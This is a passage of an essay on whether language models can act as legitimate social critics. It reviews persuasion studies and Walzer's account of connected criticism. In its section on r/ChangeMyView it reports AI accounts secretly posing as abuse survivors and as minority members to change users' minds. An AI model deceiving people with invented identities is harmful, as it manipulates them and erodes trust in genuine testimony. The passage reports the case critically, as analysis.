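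People may not pay much attention to the reasons either. *Justification optional* reports an experiment in which 1,269 people received advice on a moral dilemma. The researchers varied whether the advice came with an ethical justification and whether it seemed to come from a chatbot or a human moral adviser. Participants accepted advice as readily without reasons as with them, whichever adviser it seemed to come from. The study suggests that people facing a dilemma welcome any advice that offers a way out.

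Landes (2026) had a model give moral recommendations with good reasons, absurd reasons or none. Good reasons persuaded people no more than no reasons did, though absurd ones may have made the recommendations less persuasive.

Readers can check a reason no matter who presents it, but these experiments suggest that they often don't. The same problem arises with human advisers, but a model advises so many people that a bad verdict from it can do more harm.

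People may scrutinize criticism more closely than advice. A woman who can't decide whether to tell her sister a painful truth has no position to defend, and an answer is a relief. If she has already told her and a chatbot says that it was cruel, she has good reason to look for flaws in the argument. The conspiracy conversations in *Just the Facts* are closer to this second situation, because participants started with a belief they were attached to. When the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, it reduced people's confidence in the theory by about 7 points less than usual. Halving the length of the conversation made no clear difference. So people who resist a claim do seem to notice whether the critic offers evidence and arguments.

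### Resentment and partisanship

People can resent a chatbot for telling them what to do. Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, asked 158 people to imagine they were about to do something inadvisable, such as ordering a burger and fries or watering the garden with a hosepipe, and to tell a chatbot about it. One version bluntly told them not to do it and what to do instead. Another politely asked whether they had considered an alternative. A third expressed disapproval as if by accident, then corrected itself.

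The researchers measured reactance, the irritation people feel when something seems to threaten their freedom to choose. The blunt chatbot provoked more of it than the polite one and made people less inclined to change their plans. The polite chatbot was the most persuasive but bored people. The one that seemed to let things slip persuaded better than the blunt one and amused people more than either of the others.

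The study had no human adviser for comparison, so we can't say whether a person would have caused more irritation. But it shows that people don't always treat a chatbot's disapproval like a reading on an instrument. They can feel bossed about by it, even though the blunt chatbot had no power over what anyone ate for lunch.

A chatbot can also lose its apparent neutrality. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held views on economic policy that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control works or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each had a short conversation with ChatGPT, which tried to correct the mistake. Some were first warned that its training data favoured sources from the party they opposed. The strongest warning included a picture of OpenAI's Sam Altman with either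 Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi, whichever the participant was expected to dislike.

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, 28% less. Among people who had strongly held the view, 34% of those who saw no warning gave it up completely, compared with 22% of those who saw the strongest one. A milder warning of the same kind weakened the effect nearly as much, and both weakened it more than a general statement that models can be biased. Democrats and Republicans didn't differ significantly.

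In the transcripts, people who had read the strongest warning wrote and argued more but were not noticeably more dismissive. The Wyoming students similarly spent longer answering the critic from Colorado. So people can come to treat a model much like an outside critic if they learn that it belongs to the other side, although the model remained about three-quarters as persuasive. The mistakes were about economics, however, and ChatGPT did not criticize anyone's party.

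### Not worth arguing with

People may be easier to persuade when they don't argue back. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. They thought they were talking to either an AI or another participant, but a language model wrote every reply and always argued against their view. Participants who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded as a result. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people, often because they thought that it had no real opinions or that its position was fixed.

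*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* found a similar pattern in debates. The odds that people would move towards their opponent's view were about 37% higher when they thought they had been debating an AI. But they guessed after the debate, so some may have concluded that their opponent was an AI because they had been persuaded. Ballot and colleagues found no clear difference in how much people argued back, and in their experiment AI was the less persuasive source. So the tendency to accept what a chatbot says without arguing may be limited to subjects that people don't care much about, such as when to go running.

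The tendency would matter to Walzer even where it makes a model more persuasive. His local judge earns authority by arguing with the people he criticises, which requires them to think he could lose. Someone who gives way because there is no point in answering hasn't recognised the critic as a fellow participant. A model often will change its verdict when a user pushes back, so the belief that it can't be moved is mostly wrong. But it changes its verdict because of sycophancy, and a critic who gives in to anyone who persists isn't worth arguing with either.

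### What people say and what they do

Ratings of human critics overstate how much people will act on their criticism, and the same seems to be true of AI. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung 2026), participants decided on a donation after discussing it with an AI chatbot, another person or nobody. Participants thought the AI more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human, but also more sycophantic. The AI offered more facts and was more likely to give an opinion and justify it. But donations did not differ between the three groups.

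*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people that compared AI with human persuaders, including champion debaters. In the last experiment, AI was nearly three times as effective in conversation as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

The studies probably reached different results largely because they gave AI different tasks. Cheung's chatbot gave advice, and a chatbot that people find sycophantic may not change their views much. The AI that raised money for Save the Children was competing with professionals to persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute its success to how quickly it could produce information. Experts who had trained against it could match it once the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. This suggests that the messages,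 rather than their source, persuaded people, so the result gives little reason to think that people would accept a moral criticism more readily because a machine had made it.

### An experiment on criticism of one's own group

None of these experiments compared how participants received criticism of their own group from an AI, a member and an outsider. The existing evidence is mixed on what such a comparison would show.

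People seem to receive criticism from fellow members better largely because they credit members with good will. They think AI has nothing to gain, but that isn't the same as thinking it wishes them well. An AI may therefore escape suspicion of its motives and still not be accepted as a member.

It is also an open question whether bystanders would hold a chatbot to the rule they seem to enforce against outside critics. People might find it rude for a machine to call their country racist, or they might find it no ruder than a set of statistics.

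An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving Australians the same criticism, attributed to an Australian, a foreigner or a language model. It should be real social criticism, unlike the bare insults in the three-country study. It might say that a country which promises everyone a fair go leaves poor families waiting years for public housing. The wording would have to avoid "we" and "they", so that only the named source changed. Half the participants would read a sound argument and half a poor one. The quality of the argument seems to make no difference when the critic is a human outsider, and the experiment would test whether the same is true of AI.

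Participants would then answer separately whether the critic has anything to gain and whether it wants Australia to do well, two questions that most studies have combined. They could also write a reply, which would show whether they thought the critic worth answering. A behavioural measure is harder to design. Withholding prize-draw tickets from the critic won't work, because a model has no use for a prize. Participants could instead give up some of their own payment to keep the comment out of a published collection.

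The experiment would need roughly 390 people for each critic, or 1,200 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* = 0.2, which is about what the three-country study found for behaviour. Detecting a difference of the same size in how much a good argument helps one critic compared with another would take about four times as many people.

If people object only to bad motives, the model's criticism should be received about as well as the Australian's, and perhaps better. If they reward good will, its reception should fall between the Australian's and the foreigner's. If they are enforcing a rule about who may criticise whom, it should be received no better than the foreigner's, and Canadian bystanders should also object to it. The second result seems most likely, because people have readily called AI unbiased but have been much less willing to prefer it for moral judgement.

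A single experiment in Australia wouldn't settle the question. Chinese bystanders hardly punished outside critics at all, so the answer may vary between countries. It may also change over time, if Ballot and colleagues are right that people have become more suspicious of chatbots. Researchers might need to recruit a new sample in two years to compare with this year's.

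## Speaking as a member and speaking through one

In an experiment like that, readers would know when a model was speaking. But a model's criticism can also reach people in a member's voice, either because the model presents itself as a member or because a real member adopts what it wrote and says it herself.

### A chatbot with a party

One line of instructions is enough to make a chatbot speak as a Democrat. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, used this to separate people's party from their opinions, which usually go together in politics. They recruited 1,983 American adults, all Democrats or Republicans, who each chose a political issue and wrote down a position on it. Each then exchanged a few messages with a chatbot, which spoke for the participant's own party or the other one, and agreed or disagreed with that position.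 Participants knew they were talking to a machine.

Before and after, the researchers asked how warmly people felt towards each party on a scale from 0 to 100. At the start, people felt 47.5 points warmer towards their own party. The table shows the effect of three of the chatbots, compared with one that belonged to the participant's party and agreed.

| Chatbot | Gap in warmth between parties | Satisfaction with the conversation (1–5) | Willingness to have more such discussions (1–5) |
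|---|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagreed | −3.12 | −0.80 | −0.23 |
| Other party, agreed | −5.29 | −0.28 | −0.63 |
| Other party, disagreed | −3.02 | −0.71 | −0.82 |

The reduction in the last row disappeared when the researchers counted only people who had correctly identified the chatbot's stance, so it may not be real. The first row is the closest to Walzer's critic. People enjoyed being contradicted by a fellow member least, but it put them off further discussion much less than the other two conversations did.

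The gap narrowed in that row mostly because people cooled towards their own party (by 2.28 points). A critic of Walzer's kind wants the common enterprise to succeed, so she would not want her listeners to care less about it. She would not have persuaded them either, since participants' own positions on the issue didn't measurably move. The effect was statistically significant only among Democrats, and only on subjects other than the economy.

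At least four weeks later, 1,627 of the participants answered the questions again, and nearly all the effects had disappeared. But people who had talked to a disagreeing member of their own party still thought their party stood further from them on the issue, by about 4 points out of 100. Kim and colleagues suggest that such conversations may correct an exaggerated idea of how alike a party's members are. That is possible, but the researchers had assigned the chatbot's stance at random, so its disagreement was no evidence of what anyone in the party thinks, whereas a real Democrat's disagreement would show that at least one Democrat holds that view.

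### False members on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich went much further and secretly used AI accounts to take part in the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView between November 2024 and March 2025. On the forum, which has about 3.8 million users, people post an opinion that they accept may be flawed and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes their mind, they award its writer a "delta".

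Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) describe the procedure in *How Far Did They Go?* For each post, language models wrote sixteen possible replies, a judge model ranked them against one another, and the winning reply was posted after a random delay. In one version of the experiment, the model writing the reply was also given the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political leaning, which another model had guessed from the poster's earlier comments.

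The forum's moderators, writing as the CMV Mod Team (2025) in *META*, told members that one of the accounts had claimed to be a rape victim, another a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and another a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. One wrote in detail about being abused by an older woman when he was fifteen.

According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the researchers' draft reported 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, with success rates of 17 to 18%, compared with about 3% for human commenters. Since 137 is only about 8% of 1,783, the researchers presumably left out some comments when calculating the rates, but even 8% would be well above the human figure. The Decoder also reports that the researchers falsely told the models that the users had given informed consent and that there was no need to worry about ethics.

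The moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers in March 2025, after it had ended, and told the forum on 26 April. Their rules forbade undisclosed AI, and they said they would have refused permission. They complained to the university, requesting an apology and asking that the results not be published. The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter review, but thought the risks minimal and the findings too important to suppress.

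The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025) reports that Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. A university spokeswoman said the commission had advised the researchers beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but that its advice wasn't binding. The researchers apologised for the disruption but defended the secrecy, arguing that bad actors won't ask for consent, so a study of people who know about the persuasion can't show how people behave when they don't. They still decided not to publish.

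Other researchers were mostly critical. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. The Oxford bioethicist Angeliki Kerasidou told The Washington Post that research of high social value can sometimes justify deception, but that researchers should involve the communities they study when planning it.

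The researchers' argument about bad actors has some force. But the university's commission asked whether the bots had hurt the people they replied to, while the moderators also asked what the bots had done to the forum. Membership depends partly on recognition, and this community had already said whom it would recognise. It called itself "a decidedly human space", and the researchers knowingly got around its rule.

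### Why anyone would forge a membership

Someone who had read the research on insiders and outsiders and wanted to invent a critic of Black Lives Matter would choose a Black man. Posing as one makes sense only if readers care who is speaking. If they had judged the argument by its reasons alone, the accounts could have given the reasons and left out the biography.

That shows what the deception relied on, but not that the biographies changed anybody's mind. Jaidka and Ahmed studied 1,532 of the comments, released by the moderators. The account claimed an identity of its own in 43% of them and appealed to personal experience in 65%. Earlier studies of the same forum had found that most human counter-arguments contain no claim to authority. An AI model coded the comments, though the researchers checked samples, and the human comments came from other threads. The release also doesn't show which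 version of the experiment each comment belonged to. Nobody varied the biographies at random, so we can't tell whether they helped win the deltas. The version given no information about the poster did almost as well as the one given some.

The setting was also unusually favourable, because everyone the accounts replied to had asked for an argument. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested hidden persuasion on people who had not asked for it. In a field experiment with 3,160 people, some used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people moved their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations,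 or 21 points. Kalla's chatbot hid its purpose but never pretended to be a person, so the result is little evidence about accounts that pose as survivors, though it gives some reason to doubt that a machine's persuasiveness comes from secrecy.

The damage to real members doesn't depend on how many minds changed. The researchers called their contribution negligible, and 10 to 15 comments a day is a negligible share of the traffic on a forum that gets about 7,000. But very few men say in public that a woman abused them when they were boys, so one invented survivor might provide half the testimony in a thread on that subject. Men who tell the truth about such abuse already have trouble being believed, and a reader who learns that one survivor was invented has a reason to doubt the next one, who may be real.

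He also can't easily prove that he is who he says he is. Someone who argues from published figures can point to them, but "I was fifteen" is evidence only if it is true of the speaker. Retraction Watch quotes Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asking, "Are people going to trust that they aren't engaging with bots?"

There are signs that AI use may weaken trust within online communities. In interviews for *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026), contributors who suspected that others were using automation either withdrew or asked for stricter moderation. In *PeerPen* (2026), people who tried an AI writing aid for online mental health support expected that once such tools were widely known, readers would doubt replies that a person had written unaided. Both studies are small and record what people say and fear, and neither measures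 how much trust has fallen. But the worry is reasonable, and a rule that AI must identify itself would only partly address it, because honest users would obey the rule and readers would still have to wonder about everybody else.

### Usbek's mask

A member can borrow an outsider's voice without doing this kind of harm. In Montesquieu's *Persian Letters* (1721), Usbek, a Persian nobleman, travels in France and writes home about the peculiar things he sees. Walzer mentions Usbek when allowing that connected critics may "play at detachment" if it suits them. He insists that the social critic is Montesquieu, a well-connected Frenchman, and not the Persian he invented: "Persian naivete is a mask for French sophistication."

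Montesquieu deceived people a little too, since he published the book anonymously and claimed only to have translated the letters. But French readers lost nothing when they found out, because they could judge for themselves whether Usbek was right about them, and Montesquieu knew France better than Usbek did. The Reddit survivor, by contrast, claimed an experience at fifteen that nobody behind the account had had.

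A parishioner could use a model much as Montesquieu used Usbek, his Persian traveller. She could ask it what a stranger would find odd about the parish's accounts and read the answer aloud at the annual meeting. Everyone would know that she had chosen to read it, and why. The comparison fails in one respect, because Montesquieu made up everything Usbek noticed, whereas the model's answer might include something she had never noticed. Mill is a better guide to a member who learns her criticism from somebody else.

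### What Mill did with what he learned

John Stuart Mill published *The Subjection of Women* in 1869, a decade after the death of his wife, Harriet Taylor, who had written in favour of votes for women. Mill probably learned from her, as Walzer says, and he could take what she told him to places she couldn't go, such as Parliament, where he sat for three years and in 1867 moved an amendment that would have given some women the vote. Walzer thinks critics have to lend their voices to oppressed people, who know they are oppressed but are kept by others from speaking in public. In Walzer's view, Honneth's critic instead says what he himself wants to say on their behalf.

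Taylor knew what the law did to wives, and Mill had the public's attention. When a model takes part in criticism, much depends on who supplies the knowledge. Suppose a care worker who finds writing hard tells a model that her employer doesn't pay her for travel time between clients, and it turns her account into a clear letter. She has lost nothing by using it, because the grievance is hers and the model has supplied sentences, as a literate neighbour might once have done.

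Suppose a student who has never met a care worker asks a model for a letter about care workers' conditions and signs it. He may well be right, because the model has learned from the words of many people who did such work. But no care worker has told him anything, and he can't tell whether the letter describes what troubles care workers in his town. He is closer to Honneth's critic than to Mill, though he could easily change that by talking to one of them.

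### Making a draft one's own

When a model drafts a letter for the student or the care worker, the demand in it is still the demand of the person who sends it. Strictly, the sender has or lacks standing, and the letter itself has none. We already treat politicians this way, since voters hold them to every promise in a speech that someone else wrote.

A politician can hardly disown a promise by saying he didn't understand it, but listeners may fairly doubt that a parishioner means what she reads out if she can't explain it. Suppose her letter accuses the treasurer of "structural underinvestment in the fabric of the hall" and she can't tell him what that means when he asks. She has then delivered a message, much as Jonah did. To speak for herself, she needs to be able to say in her own words what is wrong, show which figures the criticism rests on, and notice if the treasurer's reply answers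 it, though she needn't have thought of the point herself.

She may reasonably go home and ask the model about his answer, as people go back to a lawyer. But if she comes to think the treasurer is right, she has to say so, even though the model could keep producing arguments for her side. Her concession at the meeting commits her, unlike one that a model makes in somebody else's conversation.

Models also write indignation easily, so the letter may be angrier than she is, or may condemn the treasurer for a lack of openness that never bothered her. By Todd's test of commitment, she should cut the parts that express values she doesn't hold. Her own record also matters. If she chaired the committee that put off the repairs, "You're involved in it yourself" is a good reply to her, whoever wrote the letter.

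Arguing helps people understand what they think. Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*, interviewed 21 professional philosophers in the United States, some of whom said that conversation with colleagues forced them to justify ideas they had taken for granted. None thought the models of the time could reliably do the same. They found the models too neutral and too servile, and called them "bland" and "cowardly". Models have improved a great deal since, but a user who asks for a stronger letter will still generally get one rather than an argument. The parishioner would probably learn more by asking the model to argue the treasurer's side before she meets him.

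She also has to sit near the treasurer next Sunday, and accepting that awkwardness is some evidence that she means well. But letters are easy to draft, so if thirty parishioners send him letters with the same phrases, he can't tell whether thirty people are unhappy or one unhappy person has sent a draft round. Petitions have always had many signatures under one text, but their readers can see that the text is shared.

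### Admitting the help

She could tell people that a model helped her. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments, with 399 people in total, on how this affects people's opinion of a sender.

In the first, 119 people imagined organising a neighbourhood event with a friend called John. The event goes badly and people criticise it harshly at a community meeting. Some participants then read a message in which John apologises, and others read one in which he blames them. Half of each group saw a label saying that parts of the message "were written with the help of AI". ChatGPT had written all the messages, so within each group only the label differed.

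Participants rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person would be to write such a message, and then how likely a cold person would be. The researchers divided the first rating by the sum of the two. Ratings of 8 for a warm person and 2 for a cold person give 0.8, which makes the message a fairly good sign of warmth. A result near 0.5 means the message shows very little about its sender's warmth.

Without the label, an apology was a stronger sign that John was warm, and blame was a stronger sign that he was cold. The second experiment added thanks and boasting. People thought senders less warm when their thanks or apologies were labelled, but not when their boasting or blame was. So readers treat a labelled message as weaker evidence about the sender, whether it reflects well or badly on them, rather than simply thinking worse of anyone who uses AI.

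A critic might welcome this, since the label would make her look less cold when she writes a harsh letter. But Walzer's critic needs both her harshness and the affection that goes with it to count as hers. If readers learn less about the writer from a labelled letter, the label should also weaken the credit for good will that members seem to get. Nobody has tested this directly. The participants read blame or an apology from an imaginary friend, not a letter from someone who was angry with her parish because she loved it.

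If the label does have this effect, the parishioner can make up for it by coming to the meeting and answering questions, since the treasurer would learn much more about her that way than from her prose. If she hid the help, the letter would keep its full effect for as long as nobody found out. If somebody did, people would also doubt the letters her neighbours had written by themselves.

### Drafting for a whole group

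A group can also adopt a model's words. In 2024, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* in *Science*. It describes a system called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who holds that rules are legitimate if the people they affect could agree to them in free and reasoned discussion. Members of small groups in Britain each wrote an opinion on a public question. The system drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and chose one by a simulated vote. The members then criticised that statement, and the system revised it.

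The study's 5,734 participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Group members' views on the question also tended to move closer together.

Here the members supplied the knowledge, as the care worker did, and they could object to the wording. But the system looked for a statement the whole group would accept, which is a poor way to find criticism that most of them would rather not hear. The researchers found that the successful statements incorporated dissenters' objections while respecting the majority's position. That is good mediation, but if most of the group had been lenders, Amos's complaint about the cloaks would not have been recognisable in the final statement.

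Participants also only had to rate the statements, and no one asked them to defend one to somebody it criticised. If a parish used such a system to write a complaint to its bishop, some parishioners would still have to sign it and go to see him.

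## When criticism from a model is imposed

A bishop can ignore a parish's complaint, whether a parishioner, a committee or a model drafted it. Criticism is imposed when power or manipulation takes that freedom away. Walzer suspects that detached critics are especially prone to imposing their criticism. If he is right, a language model's criticism is worrying even when it is sound, because the model is so loosely attached to everyone.

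### From a foreign doctrine to force

Walzer starts from a critic whose standards come from outside the society he criticises. Most people there don't hold those standards, so his appeals to them fail to persuade. Walzer grants that many such critics stop there, since people who cultivate detachment tend not to be zealots. But a critic who insists on results has few options, because he can't remind people of what they already believe, as Amos did. He can play on their beliefs and grievances without sharing them, or he can acquire power and make them comply. Walzer concludes that disconnected criticism "presses its practitioners toward manipulation and compulsion".

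A critic who no longer feels drawn to his own society's values may also lose interest in improving it and want to replace it altogether, which Walzer likens to conversion and conquest. Few people will agree to give up most of what they value, so this critic will need force sooner than one who wants to change a single law.

Walzer's main example is the Bolsheviks, who brought their theory home from abroad, took power under Lenin in 1917, and then ruled the country as if they had conquered it. He borrows Gramsci's remark that they compelled the people "to an enforced awakening". The Bolsheviks did pay attention to Russian grievances, and Lenin wanted his party "to collect and utilize every grain of every rudimentary protest", but he valued the protests mainly as a means to a revolution whose aims came from elsewhere. Walzer thinks this left the Bolsheviks sounding incomprehensible when they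 talked Marxist theory and insincere when they didn't.

Events that Walzer doesn't mention fit his account well. The Bolsheviks began by giving the villages a land reform copied largely from the Social Revolutionaries, the rivals whose criticism Walzer prefers. In the Constituent Assembly elections of November 1917, the Social Revolutionaries still won the most votes and the Bolsheviks about a quarter. Lenin's government let the assembly meet once, in January 1918, then closed it. By that summer the government was sending armed detachments to the villages to take grain.

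### Detached critics who compel nobody

Brian Barry wrote in the London Review of Books that *The Company of Critics* sets out to commend one kind of criticism and denigrate others. Walzer's most serious charge against the other kinds is compulsion, but his own second example poses a problem for that charge.

Freud attacked the sexual morality of his time. Walzer thinks he could have done so in the name of liberal freedom, but Freud argued from a psychological theory that his contemporaries had never heard of and often found outrageous. Walzer says that a politics built on this theory would be manipulative. That may be true, but Freud didn't build one. He wrote books and treated patients who came to him, and many people who shared none of his starting points ended up talking about repression and the unconscious. So the fact that people don't hold a critic's standards is weak evidence that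 argument won't move them, since people do sometimes take up a foreign idea because somebody explained it well.

Connected critics can also compel. According to the second book of Kings, a lost book of the law turned up in the temple at Jerusalem during King Josiah's reign. Josiah had it read to the people, who agreed to keep it, and then he enforced it. He pulled down the altar at Beth-El, about a century and a half after Amos preached there, and killed the priests of the northern shrines. His standards were local, since they were Israel's own covenant. The Social Revolutionaries are another awkward example, because their party had a terrorist wing, which assassinated the Russian interior minister in 1904.

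Josiah and Lenin held very different kinds of doctrine, but both had an army to impose it. A critic's disconnection from the people he criticizes probably contributes less to imposition. A ruler who appeals to what his people believe gives them a standard they can use to criticize him, as Walzer's Egyptian scribe used the pharaoh's promise of justice. Few Russian villagers were in a position to tell Lenin that he had misread Marx.

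Walzer's argument is about a critic who goes wrong by wanting to succeed, so it doesn't fit a model neatly. A chatbot that has told a user her employer is underpaying her doesn't ordinarily check whether anyone has acted on the criticism. The wish for results usually belongs to whoever sets the model to work. For example, the undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit invented their biographies in an experiment that researchers had designed to change minds. To find out whether a model's criticism is imposed, we have to look at the arrangement people have built around the model.

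### The humanities grants

The best documented arrangement of this kind comes from the US government. In early April 2025 it ended more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities, the federal agency that pays for research in subjects such as history and philosophy. Scholarly associations and individual writers sued, and the judge describes what happened in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon 2026).

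Two young employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office associated with Elon Musk, selected the grants for termination. One of them, Justin Fox, ran hundreds of grant descriptions through ChatGPT. According to Techdirt's *Court To DOGE Bros*, he asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. The answer had to begin with yes or no and be under 120 characters. IBTimes UK's *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants* reports that Fox testified that he hadn't defined DEI for the system and didn't know how it interpreted the term. CBS News reports that the staff admitted they hadn't examined applications or underlying materials when they flagged grants.

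"Yes" is a label and hardly social criticism, but it worked as an accusation here, partly because officials controlled the outcome and chose to act on the label. The government argued that ChatGPT had decided which grants to cut. Judge McMahon rejected this and called ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument". That seems right, and ChatGPT wasn't the only instrument. ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) reports that the two men also used a list of keywords.

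Chatbots usually control much less than this. If one declines to write an offensive joke, it withholds only its own help, and the user can still write the joke or try another product. Refusing to help would matter far more if the chatbot were the only way to apply for a pension.

The people who lost their grants had also never accepted the standard that counted against them; they had accepted a different one when they applied. Peer reviewers, agency staff and a council of private citizens had assessed the proposals, and the agency's heads had historically followed the council's advice more than 90% of the time. The law that set up the agency directs it to support work that reflects "the diversity and richness of our American cultural heritage". A connection with diversity, which the law had treated as a merit, became a fault after the awards were made. The government replied that it was carrying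 out a new president's directives, and an elected government can reasonably want to fund different things in future. McMahon points out that the law is much more lenient about grants already awarded. If a recipient substantially fails to do what the money was for, the agency can count that against her later applications, stop her using its name, or make her print a disclaimer.

The recipients could not usefully answer either. Their notices were all materially identical, so a philosopher writing about consciousness and a biographer of the playwright Larry Kramer learned nothing from them about what was wrong with their own projects. Elizabeth Kadetsky, who teaches English at Pennsylvania State University, had a $60,000 grant for a book about a 1962 temple theft and the trade in stolen antiquities. The agency had required her to take a year's leave for it, and her notice came four weeks before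 the leave was due to start. She was among those who sued. In May 2026, a week after her grant year would have ended, the judge ruled that the terminations were unlawful and violated the First Amendment.

### A billion users and one tenant

A model can also reach many people at once. CTV News reports that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, and Sacra, a research firm, quotes an OpenAI product lead who put the figure at 1.2 billion on 2 November. If one in a thousand of those 1.2 billion users asked it each week whether they had treated a relative fairly, it would give 1.2 million verdicts weekly, far more than any newspaper columnist has.

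A model's reach alone doesn't impose its criticism, since each user can close the window, and there doesn't seem to be a documented case where popularity alone made a model's criticism inescapable. But reach does remove second opinions. A woman who dislikes what one advice columnist says about her can read another. If her brother, her boss and her landlord all consult the same model, she may keep hearing the same judgement from people who think they reached it separately.

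This becomes serious when a model has both reach and control. Suppose that five landlords each wrongly turn down one good tenant in ten, and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that all five will turn down a given good tenant is one in 100,000. If they all rely on one model that makes the same mistake every time, the chance is one in ten. No landlord has become stricter or less accurate, but a good tenant the model misjudges is now turned down by all five.

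### One housing rule, five critics

To sort cases like these, it helps to ask whose standards the criticism invokes, who asked for it, whether the people criticised can reply and change the outcome, and what happens if they reject it.

Imagine a town whose housing charter promises a home for every family. The town has few homes to give, so the council ranks families by points. A family gets one point for each year it has lived in the town, up to ten, and six more if it is overcrowded. A family that has spent twelve years in a sound but expensive flat gets ten points. A family of five that arrived last spring and shares a single room gets six. Some longer-established family always needs a home, so the newcomers never reach the top of the list. The criticism that the points rule breaks the charter's promise could come from any of five sources.

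| Source of the criticism | Who asked? | Can the council reply and change the outcome? | What if the council rejects it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenant at a council meeting | Nobody, but any resident may speak | Yes | The rule stays, and she can try again |
| A foreign consultant | The council, which hired him | Yes | The report goes in a drawer |
| A chatbot that a tenant consults | The tenant | Only if she passes the criticism on | The rule stays |
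| A chatbot that adds it to the application form | Nobody | Only once it finds out | It can have the remark removed |
| A system that rescores the applications | Nobody | Not before the homes have gone | The new scores have already taken effect |

The table leaves out the question about standards because all five critics appeal to the town's own charter. Walzer would approve of all of them in this respect. But one of the five is a critic the town can't refuse, so appealing to local values doesn't prevent criticism from being imposed.

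The tenant is an ordinary connected critic. The consultant is detached, but he is harmless as long as the council can ignore him. He could do much more harm if a bank had agreed to pay for new homes only on condition that the council adopted his report. His position would then be somewhat like the imperial judge's, even though his argument was the same.

The chatbot the tenant consults is detached too. It can persuade her, and it may be wrong about the town, but she asked for its opinion and can argue with it or ignore it. If she takes its point to the council meeting, she has to answer for it herself.

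The chatbot on the application form is the hardest to place. Suppose an applicant types in the date she moved to the town, and the chatbot remarks that the points rule treats people like her unfairly and breaks the charter. She may well agree, but she needs a home and can't get one without finishing the form, so she has to read the remark. She may take it for the council's own opinion, or wonder whether her reply will affect her application. She may even give up, having just learned that the rule shuts her out. The imposition is mild, since nobody has been forced to do anything, but it falls on the wrong person. The councillors, who are the ones criticised and the only people who can change the rule, haven't heard the criticism.

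The system that rescores the applications drops the points for years of residence. The newcomers keep their six points, the family with twelve years in the town falls from ten to none, and the next empty home goes to the newcomers. This may be the fairer result, but the longer-established family did nothing wrong and loses out because of a criticism of the council. The council might have said that "every family" was always meant to include families who had waited their turn. That could be a poor reading of the charter, but whether it is should be argued at a meeting. Walzer says such arguments have "only temporary stopping points, moments of judgment". Here the system has made the judgement before the people who will live with it have had the argument.

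The council could use the same software without imposing anything like this. It could debate the rule, vote to drop the residence points, publish the new scoring, and give each family time to appeal to an officer who can change the result. The system would then apply a rule the town had chosen, which seems to be the job people are most willing to give AI. Some families would still lose out, as some do under any rule for sharing out too few homes.

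The last question can't settle a case on its own, or every court judgment would count as an imposition. Judge McMahon's ruling binds the government whether it likes it or not. But she held the government to the Constitution and to a law passed by Congress. The people who had lost their grants asked for the ruling, and the government argued its side beforehand and could appeal afterwards.

A town that is free to reject criticism can also reject criticism that is correct, and people may suffer as a result. When a society breaks the minimal code, for instance by massacring people, stopping the violation is better than protecting the society's freedom to disagree. A points rule that favours old residents does not come close to breaking that code.

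### The argument among the AI companies

In November 2026 the leaders of the main AI companies argued in public about how many decisions people should hand over to AI. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had raised the subject the month before in a lecture at Harvard, where he described a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace people as the force that drives society. He urged his audience to reject it. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people in the industry share this view because they think it inevitable, not because they agree it is good. Ball published the lecture as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), and noted that the views were his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

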